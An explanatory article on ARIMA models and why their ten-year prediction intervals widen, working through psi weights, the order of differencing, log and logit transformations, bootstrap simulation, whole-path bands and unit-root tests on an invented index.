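# Ten-Year Forecasts from ARIMA Models and Why Their Prediction Intervals Widen

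## What an ARIMA model forecasts and what its interval promises

An ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model is a statistical model that forecasts a series of measurements from the series' past values. Fitted to forty years of a price index, for example, it gives a single best guess for each future year, called the point forecast, and a range around that guess. The arithmetic is the same for one year ahead as for ten, but the ten-year forecast usually depends much more on a few choices the forecaster made while fitting the model than on the details of the recent data.

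Makridakis and Hibon (1997), in *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology*, trace the autoregressive part of the ARIMA model to Yule in 1926 and the moving-average part to Slutsky in 1937. Wold combined the two in 1938 and showed that together they can represent a large class of series. The models became practical only in the mid-1960s, when computers became affordable. In 1970, George Box and Gwilym Jenkins published a book that set out a routine for using them: differencing the series until it is stable, choosing how many terms to include, estimating the coefficients, and checking that what remains looks random. Hyndman (2001), in *ARIMA processes*, credits them with bringing the necessary material together, and some people still call these models Box–Jenkins models.

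### The parts of the model

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity in order of time, with $y_t$ the value at time $t$. The simplest time series is white noise, a sequence of unrelated random values with mean zero and constant variance. In an ARIMA model, the innovations are white noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The innovation $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of $y_t$ that the model could not predict from the past.

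The textbook section *Stationarity and differencing* defines a stationary series as one whose properties do not depend on when you look at it. Two stretches of such a series, decades apart, have the same average and spread. A series with a trend is not stationary, but one with irregular cycles can be, because nobody can know in advance where the peaks will fall.

The autoregressive part makes each value depend on earlier values. With one earlier value it is

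$$y_t = c + \phi\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\phi$ lies between −1 and 1 if the series is stationary. The moving-average part makes each value depend on earlier innovations:

$$y_t = c + \varepsilon_t + \theta\, \varepsilon_{t-1}.$$

Here a surprise this year still has an effect next year and none after that. (Many textbooks and programs put a minus sign in front of $\theta$, as Saylor Academy's *MA Model Examples* warns, so a coefficient copied from one program into another can end up with the wrong sign.)

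Both equations describe stationary series, and most series that people want to forecast over ten years have trends or wander. Differencing deals with this by replacing the series with its changes:

$$y'_t = y_t - y_{t-1}.$$

"Integrated" refers to reversing the differencing by adding the changes back up to recover the level. The order of differencing, $d$, is the number of times the forecaster takes changes before fitting the rest of the model. Forecasters often use statistical tests for a unit root, the property that a shock permanently shifts the level of a series, to help choose $d$.

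Put together, the model is

$$y'_t = c + \phi_1 y'_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y'_{t-p} + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q} + \varepsilon_t,$$

with $y'_t$ now standing for the series after $d$ rounds of differencing. The usual shorthand is ARIMA($p,d,q$): $p$ autoregressive terms, $d$ differences, $q$ moving-average terms. White noise is ARIMA(0,0,0). ARIMA(0,1,0) is the random walk, in which each value is the last one plus an innovation.

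In a model with $d=1$, the constant $c$ gives the series a drift, meaning an average change per step. The drift equals $c$ if the model has no autoregressive terms and $c/(1-\phi_1-\dots-\phi_p)$ otherwise. The statistical language R works with the drift rather than with $c$, according to *Non-seasonal ARIMA models*, a section of the textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos. Confusing the two when reading a printout will give the wrong slope for a ten-year forecast.

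### Building the point forecast one step at a time

The forecast horizon, $h$, is the number of steps between the last observation and the value to forecast. Ten years is 10 steps in annual data, 40 in quarterly data and 120 in monthly data. To forecast step 10, the model first forecasts steps 1 to 9. In *Forecasting*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos calculate a forecast by writing the equation for the future date, then replacing every future observation with its own forecast, every future innovation with zero, and every past innovation with the fitted model's error at that date.

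A small made-up case shows all of these substitutions. Take an ARIMA(1,1,1) model with $c=0.5$, $\phi=0.5$ and $\theta=0.4$. Its drift is $0.5/(1-0.5)=1$. Suppose the last two observations were 48 and 50, so that the latest change was 2, and that the model's latest error was 1. The forecast change for the first step uses both of these:

$$0.5 + 0.5\times 2 + 0.4\times 1 = 1.9,$$

and the forecast level is $50+1.9=51.9$. At the second step the latest change is itself a forecast, 1.9, and the latest innovation lies in the future, so it counts as zero:

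$$0.5 + 0.5\times 1.9 = 1.45,$$

for a level of 53.35. The third step gives a change of $0.5+0.5\times 1.45=1.225$ and a level of about 54.58.

The forecast changes are 1.9, 1.45, 1.225 and so on, with their distance from the drift of 1 halving at each step. The moving-average term drops out after the first step. By step 10 the forecast level is about 61.8. Drift accounts for 10 of the 11.8 points of growth, and the effect of recent data accounts for the other 1.8. After that, the forecast is nearly a straight line with a slope of 1.

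### The long-run shape of the forecast

When $d=0$ the forecast heads for the mean of the series. For the one-term autoregressive model with mean $\mu$ and last observation $y_n$, the recursion collapses to

$$\hat{y}_{n+h} = \mu + \phi^h (y_n - \mu).$$

The gap between the forecast and the mean shrinks by the factor $\phi$ at each step. Cryer and Chan, in their textbook chapter *Forecasting*, illustrate this with a colour measurement from an industrial process, where the estimated mean is 74.33 and $\phi=0.5705$. The last reading was 67, and the forecasts rise to 70.15 after one step, 71.94 after two and 74.30 after ten, which is practically equal to the mean.

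When $d=1$ and the model has no constant, the forecast levels off. A plain random walk's forecast levels off at the last observation, while a model with other terms levels off at a nearby value that depends on the last few observations. With a constant, the forecast becomes a line whose slope is the drift. When $d=2$, the slope can change over time, and the forecast extends the latest slope in a straight line. The table follows the cases listed in R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R*.

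| Order of differencing | Long-run forecast without a constant | Long-run forecast with a constant |
|---|---|---|
| $d=0$ | Zero | The mean of the series |
| $d=1$ | A flat line near the last value | A straight line with slope equal to the drift |
| $d=2$ | A straight line that continues the latest slope | A quadratic curve |

The table omits the numbers of autoregressive and moving-average terms, although much of the effort in fitting goes into choosing them. In Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's example of quarterly growth in US consumption, R's automatic search picked an ARIMA(1,0,3) model, and a more thorough search then found that ARIMA(3,0,0) scored slightly better. The two models describe the short-run behaviour of consumption quite differently, but both have an estimated mean of 0.745 percent a quarter, so their long-run forecasts are the same.

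So a ten-year point forecast usually contains little more than a level and a slope. One exception is a stationary series with a very long memory. If $\phi$ is 0.95 in annual data, 60 percent of today's gap from the mean is still in the forecast after ten years. With the same coefficient in monthly data, only 0.2 percent remains after 120 steps. Another exception is a series with strong cycles. Cryer and Chan fit a model with three autoregressive terms to Canadian hare numbers, and its forecasts still rise and fall with the hares' rough cycle 25 years out.

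### An invented index

A hypothetical index stands at 100 today and has 41 annual observations. The 40 yearly changes in its logarithm have an average of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.05. An average change of 0.03 in the logarithm corresponds to growth of about 3 percent a year, though growth was near 8 percent in some years and slightly negative in others.

The simplest ARIMA model for this series is a random walk with drift in the logarithm, ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant. Cryer and Chan advise leaving the constant out of a differenced model unless the average change is clearly different from zero. Here the average change is 0.03, nearly four times its standard error of $0.05/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.008, so it is clearly different from zero. The constant matters a great deal over ten years, because without it the forecast for every future year is 100.

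With the constant, each year adds 0.03 to the logarithm, and the forecasts are about 103, 106 and 109 for the first three years. For year ten,

$$100 \times e^{10 \times 0.03} = 100 \times e^{0.3} \approx 135.$$

The forecast of 135 depends only on the first and last observations. The average of the 40 changes is the last logarithm minus the first, divided by 40, because the values in between cancel. The forecast therefore extends the straight line (in logarithms) that joins those two observations. The other 39 observations affect only the standard deviation, and through it the width of the interval.

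Other values of $d$ would give very different forecasts. With $d=0$ and no trend, the forecast would move back towards the index's historical average, which is about 55 if the climb was steady. With $d=2$ and no other terms, the forecast would repeat the latest yearly change in each of the ten years. If that change were 0.08, as in a good but unremarkable year, the year-ten forecast would be about 223.

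The figure of 135 is a median, so according to the model the index is as likely to end above it as below. Cryer and Chan explain that if the logarithm has a normal distribution, its mean and median are equal, and that converting logarithms back into index values preserves the median but not the mean. After the conversion, high outcomes lie further from the median than low ones do, which raises the mean to about 137 in this case.

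### Prediction intervals and coverage

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future value with a stated probability. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, prefers this term to "confidence interval", which some textbooks use for the same thing. The distinction matters because a confidence interval is a range for a parameter, such as the drift, which is fixed but unknown. A future value is not fixed yet, so it would be uncertain even if we knew every parameter exactly.

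For the invented index, a 95% confidence interval for the drift is $0.03 \pm 1.96 \times 0.008$, or roughly 0.014 to 0.046. A 95% prediction interval for next year's change uses the standard deviation of the yearly changes, $0.03 \pm 1.96 \times 0.05$, or −0.068 to 0.128. This corresponds to an index level of about 93 to 114. A hundred times as much data would shrink the confidence interval to a tenth of its width but leave the prediction interval almost unchanged. A reader who mistakes the confidence interval for the prediction interval will think the future is much more certain than it is.

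The 1.96 in a 95% interval comes from the normal distribution, and an 80% interval would use 1.28 instead. Beyond one step, the interval widens because the forecast error combines the effects of all the innovations in between. For a model in logarithms, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's *Prediction intervals* recommends computing the interval in logarithms and then converting its two ends. The converted interval keeps the same coverage probability but is no longer symmetric around the point forecast.

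Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. The stated probability is called the nominal coverage, and good 95% intervals have actual coverage close to 95%. Coverage describes how a procedure performs over many forecasts. A single ten-year forecast has only one outcome, and if it falls inside the interval, we learn almost nothing about whether the interval was the right width.

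A 95% prediction interval applies to one horizon at a time. Chatfield points out that the chance of at least one of several future values falling outside its own interval is greater than 5%, and calculating that chance takes different techniques. The whole path therefore has less than a 95% chance of staying inside the widening shaded band that forecast charts often show.

Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five sources of forecast error: the random innovations, error in the estimated coefficients, the wrong number of terms, a model that was wrong for the past, and a model that was right for the past but stops being right. Ideally a prediction interval would allow for all five. The usual ARIMA interval allows only for the first, and Hyndman and Athanasopoulos warn that such intervals tend to be too narrow as a result.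 For the invented index, a 95% interval for year ten has 95% coverage if the yearly changes keep averaging 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.05, for another decade.

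## Computing the interval step by step

Under those conditions, the 95% interval for the invented index in year ten runs from about 99 to 184. The calculation combines the standard deviation of the innovations with the psi weights, which measure how much one innovation affects the series 0, 1, 2 and more steps later.

### The forecast error as a sum of innovations

In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of the index ten years from now equals its logarithm today, plus ten times the drift, plus ten innovations. The point forecast sets the innovations to zero, so the forecast error is their sum.

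In most other models, the effect of an innovation changes as time passes. Write $\psi_j$ for the effect of an innovation of size 1 after $j$ steps, with $\psi_0=1$. The error of a forecast made at time $n$ for $h$ steps ahead is then

$$e_n(h) = \varepsilon_{n+h} + \psi_1 \varepsilon_{n+h-1} + \dots + \psi_{h-1}\varepsilon_{n+1}.$$

The innovation in the final year has had no time to spread, so its weight is 1. Next year's innovation will have had $h-1$ years, so its weight is $\psi_{h-1}$. Because the innovations are unrelated to one another, the variance of the sum is the sum of the separate variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

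$$\text{Var}[e_n(h)] = \sigma^2\left(1+\psi_1^2+\dots+\psi_{h-1}^2\right).$$

Cryer and Chan show that this holds for every ARIMA model. If the innovations also have a normal distribution, so does their weighted sum, and the 95% prediction interval is

$$\hat{y}_{n+h} \pm 1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{1+\psi_1^2+\dots+\psi_{h-1}^2}.$$

At one step ahead, only the leading 1 remains under the square root, so the interval is the forecast plus or minus $1.96\sigma$ for all ARIMA models, as Hyndman and Athanasopoulos point out. Two models with the same $\sigma$ give equally wide intervals for next year, but their intervals for year ten can have very different widths because their psi weights differ.

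### From coefficients to psi weights

To find the weights, the forecaster first rewrites the model so that it describes the level of the series instead of its changes. An ARIMA(1,1,0) model, for example, becomes

$$y_t = c + (1+\phi)\,y_{t-1} - \phi\, y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t.$$

In general the rewritten model has $p+d$ coefficients on past levels. If we call them $a_1, \dots, a_{p+d}$, the weights follow from the recursion

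$$\psi_j = a_1\psi_{j-1} + a_2\psi_{j-2} + \dots + a_{p+d}\,\psi_{j-p-d} + \theta_j,$$

where $\psi_0=1$, weights with a negative index are zero, and $\theta_j$ is zero beyond the last moving-average term. This is the model's own equation with a single innovation of size 1 fed in and everything else set to zero.

Lecture notes by Gu (2024) include an example with $d=2$ and moving-average coefficients of −0.9 and 0.5 (in the sign convention used here). Differencing twice gives $a_1=2$ and $a_2=-1$. The first weight is $2-0.9=1.1$, and the second is $2\times1.1-1+0.5=1.7$. After that the moving-average terms drop out, and each weight is 0.6 larger than the one before.

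For an ARIMA(1,1,0) model with $\phi=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.05$, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. The coefficients on past levels are 1.5 and −0.5, so

$$\psi_1 = 1.5,\qquad \psi_2 = 1.5\times1.5-0.5 = 1.75,\qquad \psi_3 = 1.5\times1.75-0.5\times1.5 = 1.875,$$

and the weights keep halving their distance from 2. A surprise of 5 percent this year leads to further growth of 2.5 percent next year, 1.25 percent the year after, and so on, until the level is about 10 percent higher for good. The table gives the half-width of the interval, which is the distance from the forecast to either end, and sets it beside the half-width for a random walk with the same $\sigma$.

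| Horizon (years) | Newest weight | Sum of squared weights | Half-width, ARIMA(1,1,0) | Half-width, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 0.177 | 0.139 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 6.31 | 0.246 | 0.170 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 13.58 | 0.361 | 0.219 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 33.34 | 0.566 | 0.310 |

For the random walk every weight is 1, so the sum of squares equals $h$ and the variance is $h\sigma^2$. Chatfield warns against using $h\sigma^2$ as an approximation for forecasting methods in general, as some writers have recommended, because the formula is true only for a random walk and can be badly wrong for other methods. For the ARIMA(1,1,0) model, it would make the ten-year interval little more than half the correct width. The gap is larger still with a coefficient of 0.8. In Gu's notes, the standard deviation of the error after six steps is then $6.62\sigma$, compared with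 $2.45\sigma$ for a random walk.

The psi weights also determine how much a forecast changes when a new observation arrives. The revised forecast for a given date is the old one plus the latest one-step error times the psi weight for the number of steps remaining. Hitchcock, in *Prediction Limits*, applies this to the industrial colour series, where the forecast for two steps ahead was 71.94. The next reading was 65, not the forecast 70.15. The weight is 0.5705, so the forecast drops by 2.94 to about 69.0. For the invented index, if next year's logarithm is 0.05 above its forecast, the random walk's forecast for year ten rises from 135 to 142, and an ARIMA(1,1,0) forecast of 135 would rise to 149.

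### The invented index in year ten

The index follows a random walk with drift in the logarithm, so the standard deviation of the ten-year error is $0.05\times\sqrt{10}$, or 0.158, and the half-width is $1.96\times0.158=0.31$. The forecast growth in the logarithm is 0.30. The interval for that growth is therefore −0.01 to 0.61, and converting the ends gives

$$100\times e^{-0.01}\approx 99 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 100\times e^{0.61}\approx 184.$$

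Only the multiplier changes for other probabilities. A multiplier of 1.28 gives an 80% interval of 110 to 165, and 0.67 gives a 50% interval of 121 to 150. All of these intervals are calculated as if the drift were exactly 0.03, although 40 yearly changes give only a rough estimate of it.

The interval extends 49 points above the median of 135 but only 36 points below it. The two distances are equal in logarithms, which makes them equal ratios in the index. The upper end is the median multiplied by 1.36, and the lower end is the median divided by 1.36.

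That lopsidedness also raises the mean above the median. If the logarithm has a normal distribution, the mean is

$$100\times e^{\,0.3+0.158^2/2} = 100\times e^{0.3125}\approx 137.$$

The gap between mean and median grows with the forecast variance. The gap is 1 percent here and would be 4 percent with the ARIMA(1,1,0) weights.

Whether to report the mean or the median depends on the use. Cryer and Chan note that the mean minimises the expected squared error and the median minimises the expected absolute error. According to the textbook section *Transformations and adjustments*, someone summing regional sales forecasts to get a national total needs means, because medians do not add up. The older R package, forecast, returns the median unless the user asks for a bias adjustment. The newer package, fable, returns an approximate mean, according to R-bloggers' *Non-Gaussian forecasting using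 fable* (2019). Two analysts with the same data and model can therefore publish 135 and 137 without either making a mistake.

### Choosing a scale that respects natural limits

An interval computed in logarithms can never include a negative index value, because $e^x$ is always positive. The choice of scale also affects how much the series is expected to vary in future. If the index climbed steadily from 30 to 100 over the 40 years, its yearly changes in points would have a standard deviation of about 3.2. A random walk with drift fitted to the index in points would forecast 117 for year ten, with an interval of 98 to 137. That model assumes future changes will vary as much as they did on average over the past 40 years, although the index now moves by about 5 points in a typical year. It also extends the growth as a fixed number of points instead of a fixed percentage.

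Some series have an upper limit as well, such as the percentage of households with internet access. Hyndman (2014), in *Forecasting within limits*, uses a scaled logit for these. If $x$ must lie between $a$ and $b$, the forecaster models

$$y = \log\left(\frac{x-a}{b-x}\right),$$

which can take any value, and converts the results back with

$$x = a + (b-a)\,\frac{e^y}{1+e^y}.$$

Suppose a share stands at 90 percent and follows a random walk without drift on the logit scale, with an innovation standard deviation of 0.2. The logit of 0.9 is 2.20 and the ten-year half-width is 1.24, so the interval runs from 72 to 97 percent when converted back to shares. At the current level, an innovation standard deviation of 0.2 on the logit scale is equivalent to about 1.8 percentage points. A random walk in percentage points with that standard deviation would give an interval of 79 to 101 percent, which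 includes impossible values.

The limits have to be real. In *Ensuring forecasts stay within limits*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos forecast the price of a dozen eggs 50 years ahead, pretending that it must stay between 50 and 400 cents. The forecasts stay within the limits, but the made-up lower one makes the forecast distributions extremely skewed. Like the logarithm, the logit leaves the interval's stated probability unchanged, but that probability is only as reliable as the model on the transformed scale.

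### Simulating future paths

A forecaster can also compute the interval by simulation instead of using the variance formula. Starting from the last observation, the computer draws a random innovation, adds it to the one-step forecast, and treats the result as next year's observation. It then forecasts the following year from that value, adds another random innovation, and continues to year ten. Repeating this 10,000 times gives 10,000 possible futures. Removing the lowest 250 and highest 250 year-ten values leaves a 95% interval.

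If the draws come from a normal distribution, the result matches the formula apart from sampling noise. The draws can also come from the model's past one-step errors, called residuals, picked at random with replacement. This method, called bootstrapping, removes the need to assume a normal distribution. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos compare the two approaches on the Dow Jones index, which they forecast as a random walk without drift from a value of 3830. Ten steps ahead, the normal formula gives an interval of 3694 to 3966, and bootstrapping gives 3687 to 3961.

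The close agreement is partly due to the ten-year horizon. When ten independent innovations with equal weights are added, the skewness of the sum is the skewness of one innovation divided by $\sqrt{10}$, and its excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) is divided by 10. Non-normal innovations therefore distort a one-year interval much more than a ten-year one.

Simulation is most useful when the formula does not apply, as with nonlinear models and quantities that depend on several years at once, such as the lowest value the index will reach during the decade. But resampling the residuals has limits. With only 40 residuals, no simulated year can contain a worse shock than the worst of the past 40 years. Chatfield adds that resampling makes the result more dependent on the fitted model, and cites a study in which bootstrap intervals for growth curves were far too narrow.

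### Intervals for single years and bands for the whole path

The chance that the index stays inside all ten yearly intervals is below 95%. *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions* (Wolf and Wunderli, 2015) shows that the joint probability for ten 95% intervals lies between 50% and 95%. It would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, if misses in different years were independent. In a random walk they are far from independent, because the forecast errors for years nine and ten, for example, share nine innovations. An index that is outside its interval in one year will therefore often be outside in the next. For the invented index, the chance of staying inside all ten is about 81%.

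A band meant to hold the whole path must be wider than the separate yearly intervals. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build one from simulated paths. For each path, the method records the largest distance from the centre of the forecast in any year, measured in that year's standard deviations. It then takes the distance that 95 percent of the paths do not exceed and uses it in place of 1.96 in every year. For the invented index, this multiplier is about 2.56, and the band in year ten runs from 90 to 202.

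A cruder method needs no simulation. It uses a 99.5% interval for each of the ten years, so the chance of at least one miss is at most 5%, and gives 87 to 210 in year ten. Wolf and Wunderli consider bands of this kind unnecessarily wide. They also offer a looser target for long horizons, where a forecaster may accept a few misses. For example, a band for two years of monthly inflation could be designed to contain at least 22 of the 24 values with 95% probability.

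Whole-path bands can work on real data too. *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) set the width from the largest error across 96 steps in earlier forecasts from pretrained neural models. The 90% bands contained between 88 and 90 percent of complete paths.

Even accurate yearly intervals do not determine the probability of an event that involves several years. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that infinitely many models can share the same yearly distributions and still give different probabilities for such an event. Under the random walk, the invented index has only a 3 percent chance of being below 100 in year ten. Its chance of being below 100 at the end of at least one of the ten years is about 40 percent, mostly because of the first few years, when the drift has had little time to lift it. A pension fund that must top up its reserves whenever the index falls below today's level needs the 40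 percent figure, which a chart of yearly intervals does not show.

### Bands that fail to widen

A common mistake is to put the standard deviation of the forecast changes around the forecast of the level. This happens easily when a program models the differenced series and reports standard errors for that series. For the invented index, the standard deviation of each future yearly change is 0.05 however far away the year is. A forecaster who puts $\pm1.96\times0.05$ around the log forecast at every horizon gets 122 to 149 for year ten. That interval would contain the year-ten value only about 46 percent of the time.

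Adding up the ends of the ten yearly intervals for the changes makes the opposite error. It gives an interval that is too wide, 51 to 360, because it treats all ten years as equally extreme on the same side. The correct interval for the level comes from the psi weights of the level, or from simulated paths, with the changes added up along each path before taking percentiles. Comparing the ten-year half-width in logarithms with the one-year half-width is a quick check for either error. For a random walk, the ratio should be $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

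### Checking the residuals

The variance formula depends on the innovations being uncorrelated, and the 1.96 multiplier depends on their being normally distributed. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos advise plotting the residuals' autocorrelation function and histogram before computing any interval. The autocorrelation function shows how strongly each residual correlates with those one, two and more steps earlier.

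Skipping the correlation check can make a ten-year interval too narrow. Suppose the yearly changes of the invented index follow an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.5, but the forecaster fits a random walk. The standard deviation of the changes is still 0.05, so the one-year interval looks reasonable. But good years tend to follow good years, so ten-year errors build up faster than they would in a random walk. The random walk's ten-year interval of 99 to 184 would then contain the outcome about 78 percent of the time. If the latest change equalled the drift, the correct interval would be about 83 to 220.

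More data does not make the innovations normal. Wolf and Wunderli stress the contrast with confidence intervals. An average of many observations tends towards a normal distribution as the sample grows, but the distribution of a single future innovation keeps its shape. Chatfield reports that non-negative annual economic series that grow steadily often have right-skewed residuals when modelled without a transformation. Taking logarithms usually fixes this. If the residuals are still skewed or heavy-tailed, the natural next step is to resample them.

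Forty observations are enough to detect only large autocorrelations. The usual significance limits are $\pm1.96/\sqrt{40}$, or about ±0.31, so a correlation of 0.5 between successive changes would probably show up on the plot. A correlation of 0.2 would usually be missed, even though it would make the correct ten-year interval about 20 percent wider than the random walk's.

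## Choosing the order of differencing, which sets how fast the interval widens

The order of differencing affects the width of a ten-year interval much more than a missed correlation in the residuals does. It can change the width more than tenfold, even among models that give identical intervals for next year. This is because, as the horizon grows, the psi weights die out when $d=0$, settle at a constant when $d=1$, and keep growing when $d=2$.

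### How the width grows for each order of differencing

Assume for now that the forecaster knows every coefficient exactly. When $d=0$, the effect of an innovation fades. In the one-term autoregressive model the weights are $\psi_j=\phi^j$, and their squares add up to

$$1+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^{2(h-1)} = \frac{1-\phi^{2h}}{1-\phi^2}.$$

This sum cannot exceed $1/(1-\phi^2)$. With $\phi=0.5$ the limit is 1.33, and the sum nearly reaches it by year four. With $\phi=0.9$ the limit is 5.26, and the sum reaches 4.62 by year ten. At the limit, the forecast variance equals the variance of the series, so the forecaster knows only that the series will be somewhere in its usual range in the distant future.

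When $d=1$, each weight for the level is the running total of the weights for the changes. The changes are stationary, so their weights die out and the running total settles at

$$C = \frac{1+\theta_1+\dots+\theta_q}{1-\phi_1-\dots-\phi_p}.$$

For the ARIMA(1,1,0) model with $\phi=0.5$, $C$ is 2, so a surprise of 5 percent eventually raised the level by 10 percent. Once the weights have settled near $C$, each extra year adds about $C^2\sigma^2$ to the variance. The variance then grows linearly and the interval's width grows like $\sqrt{h}$, so a horizon four times as long gives an interval about twice as wide.

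When $d=2$, the level adds up running totals of running totals, and the weights themselves grow by about $C$ at every step. The simplest case, ARIMA(0,2,0), has weights 1, 2, 3 and so on, with

$$1^2+2^2+\dots+h^2 = \frac{h(h+1)(2h+1)}{6} \approx \frac{h^3}{3}.$$

The width therefore grows like $h^{1.5}$, and a horizon four times as long gives an interval about eight times as wide.

The table gives 95% half-widths in logarithms for five models, all with $\sigma=0.05$.

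| Model | $d$ | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), coefficient 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| AR(1), coefficient 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| ARIMA(0,1,1), moving-average coefficient −0.6 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Random walk | 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| ARIMA(0,2,0) | 2 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 1.92 | 5.25 |

With a median of 135, a half-width of 1.92 on the log scale gives an interval from about 20 to 920, which few people would publish for an index that has never moved more than about 15 percent in a year.

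These laws describe the long run, and ten years may be too short for them to hold. The ARIMA(0,1,1) model has $C=0.4$, so its interval in year ten is narrower than that of the stationary model with a coefficient of 0.9, and it becomes wider only in year 28. Setting $d=1$ determines the eventual shape of the interval, but its width at ten years also depends on $C$.

The table keeps $\sigma$ at 0.05 so that the rows differ only in their psi weights. In practice, software re-estimates $\sigma$ for each model. If the invented index's yearly changes are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, the changes in those changes have a standard deviation of 0.071. With that $\sigma$, an ARIMA(0,2,0) model's interval for year ten would run from about 9 to 2,050. The model's residuals would also have a correlation of about −0.5 between neighbouring years, a common sign of differencing once too often.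 Adding a moving-average term with a coefficient near −1 corrects most of this, because the term cancels the extra difference and the model behaves like a random walk with drift.

### A trend line or a random walk with drift

The choice between $d=0$ and $d=1$ is harder when a series grows steadily, because two quite different models can describe the growth. A difference-stationary series has changes that vary around a fixed mean, as in the random walk with drift. A trend-stationary series keeps returning to a fixed trend line:

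$$y_t = a + bt + u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is a stationary deviation from the line. In ARIMA terms this is a model with $d=0$ and a time trend added.

Teaching notes from Southern Methodist University, *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, derive the intervals for a trend line and a random walk with known coefficients. If deviations from the trend line are white noise, its forecast error is the deviation in the target year, so the error variance is the same at every horizon. The random walk's error variance at horizon $h$ is $h\sigma^2$. The notes simulate 100 observations of each, with a slope of 1 and random terms with a standard deviation of 2. The first series crosses its trend line frequently, while the random walk drifts away for long stretches. Ten steps ahead, the interval is the forecast plus or minus 3.9 for the first series and plus or minus 12.4 for the random walk.

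For the invented index, suppose that the logarithm follows a trend line with a slope of 0.03 and that its deviations from the line are independent from year to year. If the yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.05, the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.035. If the index is on its line today, the forecast for year ten is 135, the same as before, but the 95% interval is 126 to 145 instead of 99 to 184. If the deviations persist, with a coefficient of 0.9 from one year to the next, the interval is 110 to 166.

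The two models' point forecasts differ only to the extent that the index is off its trend line today. An index 10 percent above the line would have a trend-stationary forecast of about 122, because in that model the gap tends to close. In the random walk with drift, the gap is permanent.

Forty observations would probably be enough to rule out independent deviations, which produce a correlation of −0.5 between successive changes, but not persistent ones. With an autoregressive coefficient of 0.9, the correlation is only −0.05, far too small to detect in the residuals of a random walk fitted to 40 observations.

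According to the notes, most economists find the constant-width interval too optimistic, since outcomes fall outside it far more than 5 percent of the time, especially at long horizons. That is a reason to be suspicious of fixed trend lines in general, though it is weak evidence about any particular series.

### Unit-root tests and their low power

The usual way to choose is a unit-root test. The Dickey–Fuller test, the most common one, regresses the change in the series on its previous level and a time trend:

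$$y_t - y_{t-1} = a + bt + (\phi-1)\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

If the series returns to a trend line, a high level tends to precede a fall relative to the trend, so the coefficient on the previous level is negative. If the series has a unit root, $\phi=1$ and the coefficient is zero. The augmented version of the test adds past changes to the regression so that short-run dynamics do not distort the result.

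The null hypothesis of the unit root test is that $\phi = 1$, and it is rejected only on strong evidence. Least squares tends to underestimate $\phi$ in short samples, so even a series with a unit root tends to produce an estimate somewhat below 1. The test therefore uses stricter critical values than an ordinary regression. With about 40 observations and a trend, the estimate must be about 3.5 standard errors below 1 to reject the unit root at the 5 percent level, compared with about 1.7 in an ordinary one-sided test.

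A test's power is the probability that it rejects a false hypothesis, and the power of this test is low when $\phi$ is close to 1. If the true coefficient is 0.9, the standard error with 40 observations is roughly 0.07, so 0.9 is only about 1.5 standard errors below 1. The test will nearly always fail to reject $\phi = 1$, and the forecaster will use the random walk's interval of 99 to 184 when the correct one is 110 to 166.

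Failing to reject a unit root is therefore weak evidence that one exists. Elliott (2006), in *Forecasting with Trending Data*, notes that for many economic and financial variables theory does not imply a unit root, yet the tests fail to reject one. Some tests instead take stationarity as the null hypothesis, but in samples of ordinary size they reject it much too often when it is true.

Suppose a forecaster has 240 monthly observations, or 20 years, and wants to know whether the coefficient is 0.98, 0.99 or 1. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.01, so adjacent values are about one standard error apart. But the three coefficients give very different results for the year-ten forecast, which is 120 steps ahead. The last column assumes a year-ten median of 135 and a monthly $\sigma$ of 0.0144, which gives an annual $\sigma$ of 0.05 in a random walk.

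| Monthly coefficient | Year-ten standard deviation | 95% half-width in logs | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | $5.0\sigma$ | 0.14 | 117 to 156 |
| 0.99 | $6.8\sigma$ | 0.19 | 111 to 163 |
| 1 | $11.0\sigma$ | 0.31 | 99 to 184 |

More frequent measurements would not help much. A monthly coefficient of 0.98 is equivalent to a yearly coefficient of 0.785 ($0.98^{12}=0.785$), and over 20 years of data each is about 1.55 standard errors below 1, whether estimated from 240 monthly observations or 20 yearly ones. The strength of the evidence depends on how many chances the series has had to return to its trend, which depends on the number of years.

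### What a wrong choice costs

In *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, Clements and Hendry (2000) point out that a forecaster learns little from comparing the two models' intervals when each is calculated as if its own model were true, because at most one of the models is true for a given series. They instead work out how each model performs when the other generated the data.

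If the series deviates independently from a trend line each year and the forecaster uses a random walk with drift, the expected squared error doubles at every horizon. This happens because the forecast starts from the last observation and carries its temporary deviation forward. If the series is a random walk and the forecaster extends a trend line from the known starting point, the expected squared error is multiplied by $(h+T)/h$, where $h$ is the forecast horizon and $T$ is the number of observations. For a ten-year forecast from 40 years of data, that factor is 5.

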